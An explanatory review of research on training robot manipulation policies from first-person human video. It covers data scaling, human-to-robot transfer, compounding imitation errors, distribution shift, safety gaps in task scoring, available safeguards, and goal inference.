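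| Human video | L if D is in hours | L if D is in thousands of hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 0.0033 | 0.0240 |
| 2,000 hours | 0.0012 | 0.0219 |
| 4,000 hours | −0.0009 | 0.0198 |
| 10,000 hours | −0.0036 | 0.0171 |
| 20,000 hours | −0.0057 | 0.0150 |

On either reading, doubling the video lowers the error by 0.003 × ln 2, or about 0.002. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 hours therefore helps as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. Zheng and colleagues see no evidence of diminishing returns. That is true per doubling, but each additional hour helps less, and the tenth doubling requires 512 times as many hours as the first.

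The curve also has to flatten before about 3 million hours, where the formula, with D in thousands of hours, reaches zero error. No model could predict people perfectly, since two seamstresses looking at the same shirt may do different things.

Across the five models, those with lower prediction error had higher completion scores on the robot. If this relationship holds generally, developers could compare models on stored video before running slow robot tests. But the five models differ only in how much video they learned from, and almost any two measures that improve with more data will improve together. The result is therefore weaker evidence that a model whose error is lower for another reason, such as a bigger network, would also do better on a robot.

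### Learning from one robot demonstration

In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues gave the robot one robot demonstration of a new task, plus 100 human demonstrations recorded with matching cameras and hand tracking. The robot scored 0.88 at folding a shirt and 0.55 at unscrewing water bottles. The bottle task used three bottles, each with its own robot demonstration and 100 human ones.

These figures, which the paper calls success rates, look more like completion scores. The paper's scoring guide gives partial credit on both tasks, such as 0.4 for folding one sleeve, and a success rate of 88 percent is impossible with either 10 or 20 attempts. In most failures, the robot completed part of the task but left a fold unfinished or lost its grip on the bottle after removing the cap.

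The single demonstration was enough only for a model already trained in two earlier stages, first on the 20,854 hours of general video and then on the matched recordings, which included 4 hours of robot data. Models that lacked either stage failed. The matched recordings contained no shirt folding, but the project's page shows the robot practicing on a towel before it folds the shirt. The one demonstration therefore taught the robot to apply a familiar kind of movement to a new object.

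Some of the skill also carried over to the Unitree G1, a quite different robot with shorter arms and three-fingered hands with seven joints. On two tasks, putting a pen in a bin and plates in a rack, human video raised the success rate by more than 30 percentage points. This again required some recordings from the G1.

### A few hours of video for an experienced robot

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, started with π0.5, an already capable model that the robotics company Physical Intelligence had trained on demonstrations from many kinds of robots in many settings. For each test task, they added 3 to 5 hours of human video showing something the robot data lacked, such as a particular kitchen or a rule for sorting eggs. They mixed this video in equal parts with demonstrations of the most similar task in the robot data.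 The comparison policy learned from only the robot demonstrations.

| Task | New in the human video | Without human video | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put spice bottles on a rack | the kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy jewelry on a dresser | the bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clear a table | some of the objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sort eggs into two cartons | sorting by color | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows are success rates, the third is a score for correctly placed objects, and the fourth is sorting accuracy. Each figure comes from 20 to 40 attempts. Even with so few attempts, the spice-rack gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but the dresser gain is only about two standard errors and might shrink if the experiment were repeated.

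The egg test used six white and six brown eggs. Without human video, the robot could pick eggs up and put them in cartons, but its sorting accuracy was 57 percent, close to what guessing would give. With the video, accuracy rose to 78 percent, but this doesn't show whether the robot had learned a sorting rule or only where these eggs go.

Kareer and colleagues then repeated the experiment with versions of the model trained on less varied robot data. The human video did not improve models that had no robot pretraining (training before the final stage) or whose pretraining covered only a quarter of the available combinations of scene and task. On the dresser task, the video gave no gain even with half the combinations, and may have done some harm. Clear gains appeared at three quarters and above, and were largest when the model had also been trained on data from other kinds of robots. More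 combinations probably meant more data as well, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

These gains may arise because the models come to represent human and robot actions in similar ways. In models with little robot pretraining, human and robot recordings of the same task produced clearly separate patterns of internal signals, but the patterns overlapped in models with more varied pretraining. A model that represents a hand and a gripper reaching for a jar in similar ways can use what it learns from the hand to control the gripper. The overlap grew with the gains, but the experiment did not show that it caused them.

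The human video mostly improved the robot's choice of what to do. Kareer and colleagues sorted failures into reasoning errors, such as putting an object in the wrong place, and dexterity errors, such as missing a grasp. On the spice rack, reasoning errors fell from 39 to 6 percent of attempts, while dexterity errors fell from 29 to 23 percent. On the dresser, reasoning errors fell from 62 to 23 percent, but dexterity errors rose from 12 to 26 percent, probably because the robot more often got far enough to make them. In egg sorting, however, dexterity errors fell from 43 to 15 percent, while reasoning errors stayed at about 50 percent.

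The training setup partly explains the pattern. The human video had no labels for opening and closing the gripper, because the software could not reliably estimate how far open a hand was while it held something. The model could therefore learn gripper control only from robot data.

Kareer and colleagues also compared human video with demonstrations on the target robot itself. The two were about equally useful for the egg and dresser tasks. For clearing a table, the result was 65 percent with the robot's own data and 25 percent with human data alone. In a separate comparison on the table task, demonstrations from a different robot arm helped about as much as human video did.

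### Thirty minutes of video and no robot data

In *HumanEgo*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained policies without any robot demonstrations. For each of four tasks, a person wearing camera glasses recorded 30 minutes of demonstrations, each about 40 seconds long. The tasks were putting a croissant on a plate, restacking three cups, watering flowers by holding a spray head with one arm and opening the tap with the other, and turning a crank three times. A robot with two-jaw grippers then attempted each task 40 times and succeeded in 148 of the 160 attempts (92.5 percent). With 15 minutes of video per task, the average success rate was 75 percent.

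The method depends on describing a scene by where things are relative to each other. Software finds each object and hand, estimates its pose (position and orientation), and computes each hand's pose relative to each object. In the croissant task, the description might be that the hand is 10 cm above the croissant and pointing down. The same description can apply to a robot's gripper, and it doesn't change if the camera moves. The policy also receives an image in which software has erased the person's arm and drawn a simple gripper, much as in Phantom.

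On the flower task, a policy that received only ordinary human video succeeded in 7.5 percent of attempts. Replacing the video with images of a real robot, which removes the difference in appearance, raised this only to 32.5 percent. Adding the relative positions to the ordinary human video raised it to 85 percent, and the full system reached 95 percent. The robot's main difficulty in this setup was therefore working out the geometry of the scene, and the look of a human arm mattered much less.

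Thirty minutes of human video beat 30 minutes of teleoperation, which averaged 51.2 percent with the established imitation method ACT. Part of that gap comes from the method. When Wang, He and colleagues trained their own policy on teleoperated demonstrations of the croissant task, it reached 65 percent, compared with 95 percent from human video. People also work faster with their hands than through a controller, so half an hour yields about 45 human demonstrations but only 30 teleoperated ones. The human demonstrations were also smoother and more varied.

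The same policies also controlled two other makes of robot arm. On the croissant and cup tasks, the policies succeeded in 85 to 91 percent of attempts when the researchers changed the lighting, background or viewpoint, added distracting objects, or used unfamiliar cups and croissants. The researchers changed only one thing at a time, so these figures are weak evidence of how the policies would perform in a kitchen where everything differs at once.

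The method relies on glasses that track the hands with two cameras, and success drops sharply with only one. It estimates each object's pose once, at the start, then assumes that the object stays still until the robot grasps it and doesn't shift in the gripper afterwards. A cup that someone moves or a jar that slips breaks this assumption. Precision levels off at about 1 cm, and Wang, He and colleagues have shown transfer only to two-jaw grippers. The method would work poorly for a shirt, which has no single position and orientation from which to measure the hand.

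### Why the studies need different amounts of robot data

| | EgoScale | π0.5 with human video | HumanEgo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human video | 20,854 hours, plus 50 matched hours | 3 to 5 hours per task | 30 minutes per task |
| Robot data | 4 matched hours, then usually 100 demonstrations per task | large and varied pretraining set, plus demonstrations of a similar task | none |
| Robot hand | 22 joints | gripper | two-jaw gripper |
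| How the policy learns to use the robot's body | matched recordings and demonstrations | experience with many robots | engineers supply the conversion |

A policy has to produce commands that suit the robot's body, and human video contains no such commands. In HumanEgo, engineers wrote the rule that maps a thumb and index finger to the gripper's two jaws, measured where the camera sits relative to the arm, and left the joint movements to standard control software. That works because a two-jaw gripper has so little to control. A hand with 22 joints can go wrong in far more ways, and EgoScale needed recordings from the robot to learn which joint positions hold a card or a syringe.

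Kareer and colleagues avoided most task-specific engineering and expected one general model to learn the correspondence between people and robots. The model could do this only after broad training on robot data. Its human video can be short because it adds one new fact, such as where the spice rack stands in a particular kitchen, to many existing skills. HumanEgo's video can also be short, but that is because each policy has to learn only one task.

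The phrase "no robot data" also leaves out HumanEgo's use of existing software to find objects, follow points and estimate orientation. That software was trained on large image and video collections. The 30 minutes cover only what is specific to the task.

Estimates of how much robot data an hour of human video can replace differ just as much. *HumanNet* (2026) compares models that were pretrained on different data and then trained on the same 34 hours of robot data. The model pretrained on 1,000 hours of human video predicted robot actions about as well as one pretrained on 100 hours of robot data, and slightly better on several groups of tasks. This suggests that ten hours of human video can replace about one hour of robot data. In *HumanScale*, however, human video did better than the same number of hours of robot data.

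*HumanScale* selected its recordings for broad coverage, and an hour of varied activity can be as useful as many hours of repetition. The value of robot data also varies with how closely the recorded robot resembles the one in the test. A ratio between the value of human and robot data measured in one study therefore may not hold for another collection. The *HumanScale* result, which *EgoStudy* (2026) places next to Kareer and colleagues' finding that robot data comes first, does not conflict with that finding. *HumanScale* compares sources for the first stage of training, and its models still learn from robot data afterwards.

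Work on walking robots fits this division of labor. Shi and colleagues gave their humanoid 20 attempts per task in each setting. Adding human demonstrations raised its average score by about 20 points in the laboratory where they collected the robot data, and by about 51 points in places where they had collected only human demonstrations. Routes and ways of approaching an object transferred well, but turning the gripper precisely remained difficult, partly because a human hand's orientation doesn't correspond to a single gripper orientation.

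### Results from companies in late 2026

Dyna Robotics, an American company, has tested the largest quantities of human video. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, a newsletter article about its DYNA-2 model, gives average scores on 14 tasks after the model had also trained on robot data. The score was 20 percent with 1,000 hours of human video, 28 with 10,000, 45 with 100,000, and 53 with a million. The last increase, of 8 points, took 900,000 more hours of video.

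Performance on individual tasks can change more abruptly than the average. The robot failed every time to turn a key in a lockbox when its model was trained on up to 100,000 hours of video, but succeeded 90 percent of the time with a million hours. One task is only weak evidence, but if other skills behave this way, a smooth curve such as EgoScale's would help predict a model's average performance without showing when a given ability will appear. That timing matters more than the average to someone deciding whether a robot is safe to leave near a medicine cabinet.

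Dyna Robotics says that robots using DYNA-2 can master new tasks with just hours of local training. NVIDIA makes a similar claim for GR00T 2. According to Le Fil Robotique's *NVIDIA GR00T 2 transfère des compétences humaines aux robots* (2026), which relays another outlet's report, the model needs five demonstrations per task, in addition to the 23,500 hours of teleoperation in its training data. The five demonstrations are what a customer would need to add one more task to the trained model, so they are little evidence of whether human video could replace robot data.

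NVIDIA plans to make GR00T 2 available by the end of the year. In *What Is a World Action Model?*, the company says that the model ranks first on two benchmarks for general-purpose robot policies, MolmoSpaces and RoboArena. These ranks compare the model with its rivals but don't measure how often it would drop a part in a factory. In April, NVIDIA released an earlier model, GR00T N1.7, under a license that allows commercial use, and described it as ready for factory work such as packaging and inspection. The license is not evidence that the model does this work reliably.

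The model in *Open-HumanWAM* was trained first on 50,000 hours of human video alone and then on robot data. In RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated two-armed tasks, it succeeded in 92 percent of attempts in tidy scenes like those in its robot training, and in 69 percent in randomized scenes.

### What task scores leave unmeasured

All these scores describe the state of the objects, so they can miss rough handling. In Kareer and colleagues' egg test, the robot earned a point for each egg in the correct carton and for each carton it closed, with no penalty for a cracked shell. A croissant that reached the plate counted as a success for HumanEgo, however hard the gripper had squeezed it.

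Partial credit can also hide the part of a task that matters most to other people. In EgoScale's syringe task, throwing the used syringe in the trash is worth 0.1. A robot that transferred the liquid and then dropped the syringe on the table would score 0.9, the same as one whose only mistake was in how it first picked up the syringe. The stricter success rate would count both as failures, but it would not show that only one of them left a used needle on the table.

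None of the scoring rules in the three main studies covers how the robot behaves around a person. A simple test could have someone reach for a bottle while the robot is unscrewing it. The researchers would record whether the robot stops, how quickly it stops, and how hard it is still gripping when the person's hand arrives.

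## Failures outside the recorded conditions

A robot that learned to fold shirts from recordings of a bright factory table may have to fold them on a patterned tablecloth under a dim kitchen lamp. Researchers call a difference between the training data and the conditions of use a distribution shift. Training a robot on first-person human video always involves some shift, because a person wore the camera but a robot runs the policy.

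### Bodies, views, places and mistakes

Even at the same table, the robot's body differs from the person's. A seamstress can slide a fingernail under a hem to lift one layer of cloth, but a blunt gripper that follows the same path pushes the hem away. In *Pixel-UMI* (2026), people wearing sensors recorded demonstrations for a robot that uses its whole body. The recordings gave the robot roughly the right motion, but because they contained no robot commands, they could not fully specify what it should do in complicated contacts.

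The robot's camera may also sit higher, lower or farther forward than a person's eyes. *ENACT* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) tested vision-language models by giving them shuffled images from a simulated robot's household chores and asking for the correct order. GPT-5 mini did markedly worse when the camera's position or lens differed from a human eye's, and the models generally handled right-handed actions better than left-handed ones. These 2025 models were answering questions, not controlling robots, but developers build VLAs on models of this kind.

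A VLA can also infer the task from the camera viewpoint. If every folding demonstration was filmed from the left and every ironing demonstration from the right, the policy could choose the task by camera angle and ignore the instruction. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) examines such shortcuts in several VLAs and finds that some underlying vision-language models are much more prone to them than others.

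Objects and places differ between homes, and no dataset contains every combination of shirt, table and lamp. People usually mean this shift when they ask whether a robot will work outside the laboratory.

The robot's own mistakes can take it outside the recorded conditions even if nothing else changes. If the gripper picks up two layers of cloth instead of one, the shirt ends up twisted in a way that never occurred in the seamstresses' videos. The policy then has no example to follow and is more likely to make another mistake.

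### How small errors add up

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) calculates how much these mistakes can harm performance. Suppose folding a shirt takes T decisions. In the situations that people reached in the demonstrations, the policy chooses a different action from theirs with probability ε. In the worst case, one wrong action puts the robot in a situation from which it never recovers, and every step from then on counts as bad.

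The probability that the robot has gone wrong by step t is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, which is at most tε. Adding this up over all the steps gives the expected number of bad steps:

Σₜ [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ] ≤ ε(1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T + 1)/2

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives this informal version of the argument. The T² comes from multiplying the chance of going wrong at some point by the number of remaining steps the mistake can affect, both of which grow with the length of the task.

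With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the sum is about 4.9 bad steps per run. If each error affected only its own step, the average would be 0.1. About nine runs in ten contain no error, but in the rest the robot is off course for about half the run on average.

For an average error rate ε of 0.001 over T = 100 steps, Ross and Bagnell's bound of εT² is 10 bad steps per run. This is about twice the number expected if errors are equally likely at every step, because the bound allows errors to cluster early in the run. For example, the robot could have a 10 percent chance of error at the first step and no chance of a new error afterwards. One run in ten would then be bad from start to finish.

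| Decisions in the task | Errors that affect one step only | No recovery, errors spread evenly | Ross and Bagnell's bound, εT² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |

The bound describes the worst case, and robots usually do better. For example, a robot that leaves a sleeve slightly crooked often finishes the fold anyway. But if a developer knows only that a policy matches people's actions 99.9 percent of the time on stored video, they can't rule out the outcomes in the last column.

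### Asking an expert about the robot's mistakes

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced the usual remedy, DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Training starts with ordinary demonstrations. The robot then tries the task, and an expert says what she would have done in each situation it reached, including the bad ones. Her answers go into the dataset, a new policy trains on all of it, and the cycle repeats. After a few rounds, the data includes the kinds of trouble this robot gets into.

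Ross and colleagues show that the expected extra cost then falls to about uTε. Here ε is the error rate in the situations the robot itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always repair the damage within three steps, u is 3, and the expected extra cost in the earlier example is 0.3 bad steps instead of up to 10. If the robot tears the shirt, no later action helps, so u can be as large as T, which brings the bound back to 10. DAgger's guarantee is therefore weakest for irreversible mistakes, which often matter most for safety.

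On real robots, the expert usually corrects the robot by taking control. *EgoSteer* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot with dexterous hands on 9,606 hours of first-person human video and 187 hours of teleoperation. Operators then watched it work and pressed a foot pedal to take over when it went wrong. Three rounds of this produced 8.3 hours of corrections, which raised average success from 22.5 to 62.5 percent on four tasks on which the robot had often failed, such as placing a phone on a stand, with ten attempts per task.

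Stored video cannot replace the expert here, because it shows only how the seamstress responded to situations she got into and cannot show what she would do in new ones. She never held a shirt by the wrong layer with a two-jaw gripper. Even if she had once been in a similar situation, her recorded response would not be a robot command. Each round of training also produces a policy that makes different mistakes, so the situations that need an expert's response keep changing.

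People can, however, record recoveries in advance. In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) staged failures such as a badly placed disk or an unstable stack of cubes and filmed people correcting them. They tested the resulting policies on four tabletop tasks, with 20 attempts per task from a normal start and 20 from a failed one.

| Training data | Success from a normal start | Success from a failed start |
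|---|---|---|
| 50 robot successes | 37.5% | 0% |
| the same, plus 300 human successes | 45.0% | 0% |
| 50 robot successes, plus 300 human recoveries | 42.5% | 8.8% |
| 50 robot successes, plus 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| the same, plus 300 human recoveries | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| the same data, with the EgoRecovery method | 80.0% | 85.0% |

The second row matters most for the large video collections, which mainly show people doing things successfully. Adding 300 such demonstrations helped the robot from a normal start but not once something had gone wrong. Demonstrations of people recovering from errors helped a great deal, but only after 50 robot recoveries had connected them to the robot's own commands. EgoRecovery uses the human clips to teach the robot when a correction is needed and how large it should be, and uses the robot data to teach the direction of the correction and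 how to handle contact.

People recorded recoveries about ten times as fast as operators could teleoperate them, so recording them is a quick way to supplement the training data. But Ge and colleagues had to guess in advance which failures to stage, and they tested the robot on failures of the same general kind as those in the training data. Their results don't show that a robot could recover from a type of mistake nobody had anticipated.

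### Why continuous movement is harder

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the T² growth in the 2010 result is not inevitable. It bounds the chance that a policy trained with the usual logarithmic penalty departs from the expert at any point in a run. This chance need not grow with the task length T if the expert always acts the same way in a given situation, the network can represent that behavior, and the policy uses the same function at every step. The expected loss over the run then grows at most in proportion to T. Under these conditions, asking an expert for corrections is not guaranteed to improve on plain demonstrations.

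This works when the policy can match the expert exactly, for instance by choosing the same chess move. But a robot's movements are continuous, so its policy will almost never match the expert exactly. If the seamstress moved her hand 20 cm, the policy might output 20.1. Its success therefore depends on whether these small errors grow over successive steps.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the errors of a robot trained by imitation can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system, where disturbances die out by themselves. If each step enlarged a deviation by 10 percent, an error of 1 mm would become about 12 cm after 50 steps.

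The proof uses two physical systems that the learner cannot tell apart from the demonstrations. Each has an expert whose corrections keep it steady but would destabilize the other. Both systems are stable on their own, so doing nothing would be safe, but it would not imitate the expert. Any simple policy that imitates well will therefore destabilize one of the systems. In a simulation of a system built to be hard in this way, sending no commands led to larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy.

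The theorem covers policies that give one smooth, predictable response to each situation, with at most a fixed amount of random noise. It doesn't cover flow matching or the closely related diffusion policies, whose randomness varies with the situation, or policies that output a chunk of several actions at once. In the simulation, a diffusion policy deviated less than plain behavior cloning, and chunks of four or eight actions reduced the error further. Most of the systems trained on first-person video combine flow matching with chunks, so their developers already use the main known remedies. However, while a robot carries out a chunk without checking its camera, it can't respond to a hand that reaches into its path.

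Demonstrations that vary enough around the usual path also help. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that with such demonstrations, simple behavior cloning avoids the explosion in errors, as long as the expert's own corrections keep the system steady. Thousands of people folding in slightly different ways probably supply some of this variety, and discarding their fumbles removes some of it. But the theorem gives no general guarantee for systems that are unstable without constant correction, such as a tray balanced on one hand. For some of these systems, every method that learns only from a limited set of demonstrations fails.

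### Learning the wrong cue

A policy can also predict people's actions accurately for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from video showing both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. But when the network is driving, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A network trained without the dashboard in view drives better, even though it has less information. Mistaking something that merely accompanies the expert's action for its cause is called causal confusion.

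De Haan and colleagues produced the effect by adding the previous action to a policy's input, for example as a small number in the corner of an Atari game. In Pong, the policy with the number predicted held-out expert actions better than the one without it, but scored lower when it played. They also cite a simulated driving experiment by other researchers. A policy that could see the car's recent path predicted the human driver better than one that couldn't, but averaged 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4.

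First-person video offers similar cues. A seamstress usually turns her head towards a sleeve just before she reaches for it, so the camera's view swings first. A policy could learn to reach when the view swings. If the robot's camera is fixed, the view never swings, and the arm might hesitate or reach late. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens with human video, but the possibility is a reason not to judge a policy by prediction error alone.

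De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one network that can use or ignore each part of its input, then find out which combination of inputs works. They do this by asking an expert about a few situations where different combinations lead to different actions, or by letting the policies act and comparing their scores. Both methods need information from outside the recordings, because braking and the light always occur together there, and more footage like this can't separate them.

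### How far human video extends a robot's range

Ego4WAM is the most detailed test of whether human video can prepare a robot for new conditions. Sun and colleagues gave a two-armed robot with simple grippers 300 teleoperated demonstrations of putting three objects into a basket. They then changed either the objects (including their type, look or size) or the scene. A new scene meant a different tabletop, tablecloth or lighting, not a different building.

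| Training data for the basket task | Familiar conditions | New objects | New scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| robot demonstrations only | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| plus human video of the new condition | – | 60% | 20% |

The robot never finished the task when the scene had a new tablecloth or lamp. With 100 human demonstrations using the new objects, its success rate with those objects rose to the level in familiar conditions, although no robot demonstration had included them. Human demonstrations in the new scenes raised the rate of full success much less, but they substantially raised the partial-credit score, so the robot must often have placed only one or two of the three objects.

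All these rates are multiples of ten, so each probably comes from a small number of attempts. If there were ten attempts per rate, the rise from 0 to 20 percent is only two successes and could be luck. The rise from 10 to 60 percent is more convincing.

The cloth-folding test measured how many robot demonstrations the human ones could replace. Performance dropped sharply with 100 robot demonstrations instead of 300. Adding the 500 human demonstrations raised success to 80 percent in familiar conditions, 60 percent with new cloths and 80 percent in new scenes. With only 20 robot demonstrations, the same human data did not make up for the missing robot demonstrations.

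Sun and colleagues then added an earlier, broader stage of training on human video of many tasks and about 90 hours of robot recordings. With this stage added, 20 robot demonstrations of the test task were enough for 80 percent success in familiar conditions, 80 percent with new cloths and 60 percent in new scenes. Part of the gain comes from the robot recordings, which covered only picking and placing objects and folding towels. They contained none of the test cloths or scenes, but training on folding towels helps with folding a cloth.

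In a further experiment, Sun and colleagues separated the effect of the number of hours of human video from the effect of the number of different tasks. They used RoboDojo, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks scored from 0 to 100, to compare models trained on different selections of the video.

| Human video | Coping with new conditions | Long tasks | Precise tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 common tasks, 1,000 hours | 5.0 | 12.0 | starting level |
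| 500 common tasks, 4,000 hours | 7.8 | 16.2 | no single trend reported |
| 6,000 tasks, 12,000 hours | 7.0 | 16.2 | lower |

Training on three times as many hours of data, spread over twelve times as many tasks, gave no better results than training on the common tasks alone, and precision fell as rarer tasks were added. Sun and colleagues recommend covering common activities thoroughly before adding rare ones. Their experiment may exaggerate the harm, because every model trained for the same number of steps, so a model with 6,000 tasks got less training on each. Longer training might restore some of the lost precision.

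Video without hand-movement labels improved precision more than training on labeled movements did. The precision score rose from 5.6 to 23.5 when the model first trained only to predict upcoming images, using 15,000 hours of video. Training on labeled movements without that stage raised the score only to 8.5. When the policy could also use its predicted images to choose its movements, the precision score reached 31.2 and the average success rate across the benchmark reached 14 percent.

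The general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra has almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses on RoboDojo. It scores 33.4 for coping with new conditions, against 17.2 for Ego4WAM's best model, but only 12.7 for precision. A robot may therefore adapt quite well to an unfamiliar kitchen and still handle objects in it imprecisely, or the reverse.

### When a shift becomes a safety problem

Most of the failures described so far are easy to notice. The robot misses the basket or leaves the cloth unfolded, and someone tries again. A shift in conditions is more dangerous when the robot acts competently on an assumption that no longer holds.

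An employee of Objectways, an Indian company that sells first-person recordings to AI developers, gave NPR's Diaa Hadid a hypothetical example. Many Indian households eat from stainless steel plates. A robot that learned from recordings of such plates might grip them hard, and would do no harm even if it dropped one. The same grip could shatter a ceramic plate of the kind many Americans use. Partly for this reason, the company also pays Americans to film their housework.

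The robot's movement would look right until the plate broke. The robot would find the plate, close its gripper in the right place and use a force that had always worked. More video of ceramic plates might not fix this, because video doesn't record force. The robot would have to learn from some other source that ceramic needs a lighter grip.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports an experiment with the same structure. A robot had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it out horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. In the training data, horizontal pulls tended to go with a white background. When the background was white, the robot often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, and that book fell. The robot succeeded in 44 percent of attempts. After the researchers traced the failures to particular demonstrations and rebalanced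 the data, success rose to 84 percent.

The same pull could injure a child standing below if the object on top were heavier. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit et al., 2026) describes similar hazards, such as a robot that picks up a bag of chips as planned but crushes the chips. Other hazards depend on what objects are for. A robot may use the same arm movement to leave a blanket on a shelf, where it is harmless, or on a space heater, where it can start a fire. The harm also comes after the robot has completed its task and perhaps received a full score.

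How bad a shift in conditions is depends on more than how often the robot fails. People quickly notice a policy that fumbles in half of new kitchens. But a policy that works in nearly all of them, and puts something flammable on the stove in a few, may pass its tests and earn the owner's trust before anyone finds the problem.

### Whether wider data removes the problem

An optimist could argue that these failures reflect narrow training data. If developers recorded enough homes, plates and bookshelves, robots would face fewer new situations, and accidental links such as the one between white backgrounds and horizontal pulls would disappear.

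Much of the evidence supports this. A hundred demonstrations with new objects made a large difference in Ego4WAM, and Kareer and colleagues found that models with more varied robot training learned more from human video. Zhong and colleagues report that their robot began to recover from failed steps as they increased the human video used in training. This is the best evidence that recovery can be learned from something other than corrections, but their scores for this experiment measure overall success and progress, so the size of the effect on recovery is unclear. In de Haan and colleagues' tests, more demonstrations eventually overcame the misleading cue in some tasks but not others.

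Collecting more human video helps most with changes in appearance, because people can cheaply film more objects, rooms and lighting. It helps less with differences in the robot's body and with contact, since another million hours of video of human hands would still contain no robot commands or grip forces. It also helps less with the robot's own mistakes. These depend on the policy, so the recordings would have to cover errors that no policy has made yet.

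Recorded data also lacks dangerous situations. Sinha and colleagues argue that a dataset's value depends on how much of the world it covers, including failures and rare events, while current collections mostly show experts succeeding. Filming dangerous situations could mean deliberately putting people at risk. A company can break a few plates to teach a robot about ceramics, but it can't burn people's hands to collect examples of injuries. Simulation and ordinary internet video may fill some of this gap, though it is uncertain whether simulated contact is accurate.

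More varied training data will probably make failures rarer without showing which ones remain. That may be enough for folding shirts, but a robot that works near stoves, medicines or small children also needs safeguards that work in situations the training data didn't include.

### Available safeguards

Some methods make a policy less likely to learn the wrong cue. *When Listening Becomes Easier* introduces task scrubbing, a training method that pushes a VLA to rely on the instruction instead of the viewpoint or background. In the paper's tests, task scrubbing often eliminated the shortcuts. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) takes a related approach and reports a much smaller loss of performance than comparable methods when the camera, lighting or background changes. Both methods help without new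 recordings. But developers have to suspect a cue before they can test whether the policy has stopped using it, and they are more likely to suspect the background than, say, the time of day.

Human supervision covers a wider range of errors. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), an operator takes over when she judges that the robot is about to fail or cross a safety boundary. The system stores the last five seconds, so she can choose an earlier moment from which to correct the robot. During the handover, the command to the robot's fingers moves gradually from its last value to hers over two seconds, which prevents a sudden jerk. If the fingers were squeezing someone's hand, this would also delay them from opening fully.

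This kind of supervision relies on the operator seeing the error in time. They would probably notice a gripper that misses the plate but not one that grips it a little too hard. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) lets the operator correct a planned movement before the robot makes it. A preview could show that the robot is about to pull a book from under another. It would be less useful for grip force, which is as hard to see in a preview as in a video. A robot also saves little labor if a person has to check every movement, so developers will want to stop checking once it seems reliable.

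A robot can also produce some of its own corrections. In *Learning from Failure* (2026), models trained first on human video and then on robot experience generate better actions for failed attempts. Average success on seven real tasks rose from 40 to 81 percent. People still have to mark which attempts failed, so an attempt that reaches its goal but scratches the table can count as a good example unless someone checks for scratches. The method corrects only short stretches of movement and can't repair a plan that was wrong from the start.

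A controller outside the learned policy can cap the gripper's force or keep the arm away from a person, whatever the policy outputs. Sinha and colleagues note that engineers have decades of experience with such methods and can give strong assurances where the unsafe physical states are known. A low enough cap on force would protect the ceramic plate, but caps on force or speed wouldn't stop the robot from laying a blanket on a heater, because that movement is gentle, slow and free of collisions.

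## Whether behavior reveals the goal behind it

A robot that knew why people put blankets away wouldn't leave one on a heater. Whether it could learn the reason by watching people depends on how much their behavior reveals about their goals. Theorists studied this question long before anyone trained robots on large collections of first-person video.

### Four layers of intent

Suppose a woman wearing a head camera wipes her kitchen counter and then chops carrots on it. Her intent has at least four layers, and a robot could learn some of them and miss others.

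| Layer | In this example | What a robot might do if it missed this layer |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate target | move the cloth over the damp patch by the sink | wipe the wrong spot |
| Task outcome | a clean, dry counter | make the right movements with a dirty cloth |
| Purpose | keep dirt and germs off the carrots | wipe the counter, then chop on the unwashed stovetop |
| Limits | no bleach near food, no sweeping her daughter's homework into the sink | get the counter perfectly clean with bleach |

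The video shows the immediate target and usually the outcome. The purpose is harder to see, though later events can hint at it, such as the carrots appearing a minute later. Limits are the hardest to see because people mostly observe them by not doing things. The recording would look the same whether she refused to use bleach near food or had run out of it.

### Many goals fit the same behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described its main obstacle in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Many rewards fit a person's behavior equally well, even if the observer knows exactly what the person does in every situation and the person always acts optimally for their reward.

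Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's condition for a reward R to fit:

(Pπ − Pₐ)(I − γPπ)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every action a

Here R lists the reward for being in each state. Pπ gives the chances of moving from one state to another when the person acts as observed, and Pₐ gives the chances when they take action a instead. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The product (I − γPπ)⁻¹R is the total reward the person can expect from each state onwards. The condition requires that the observed action never leads to a lower expected total than an alternative.

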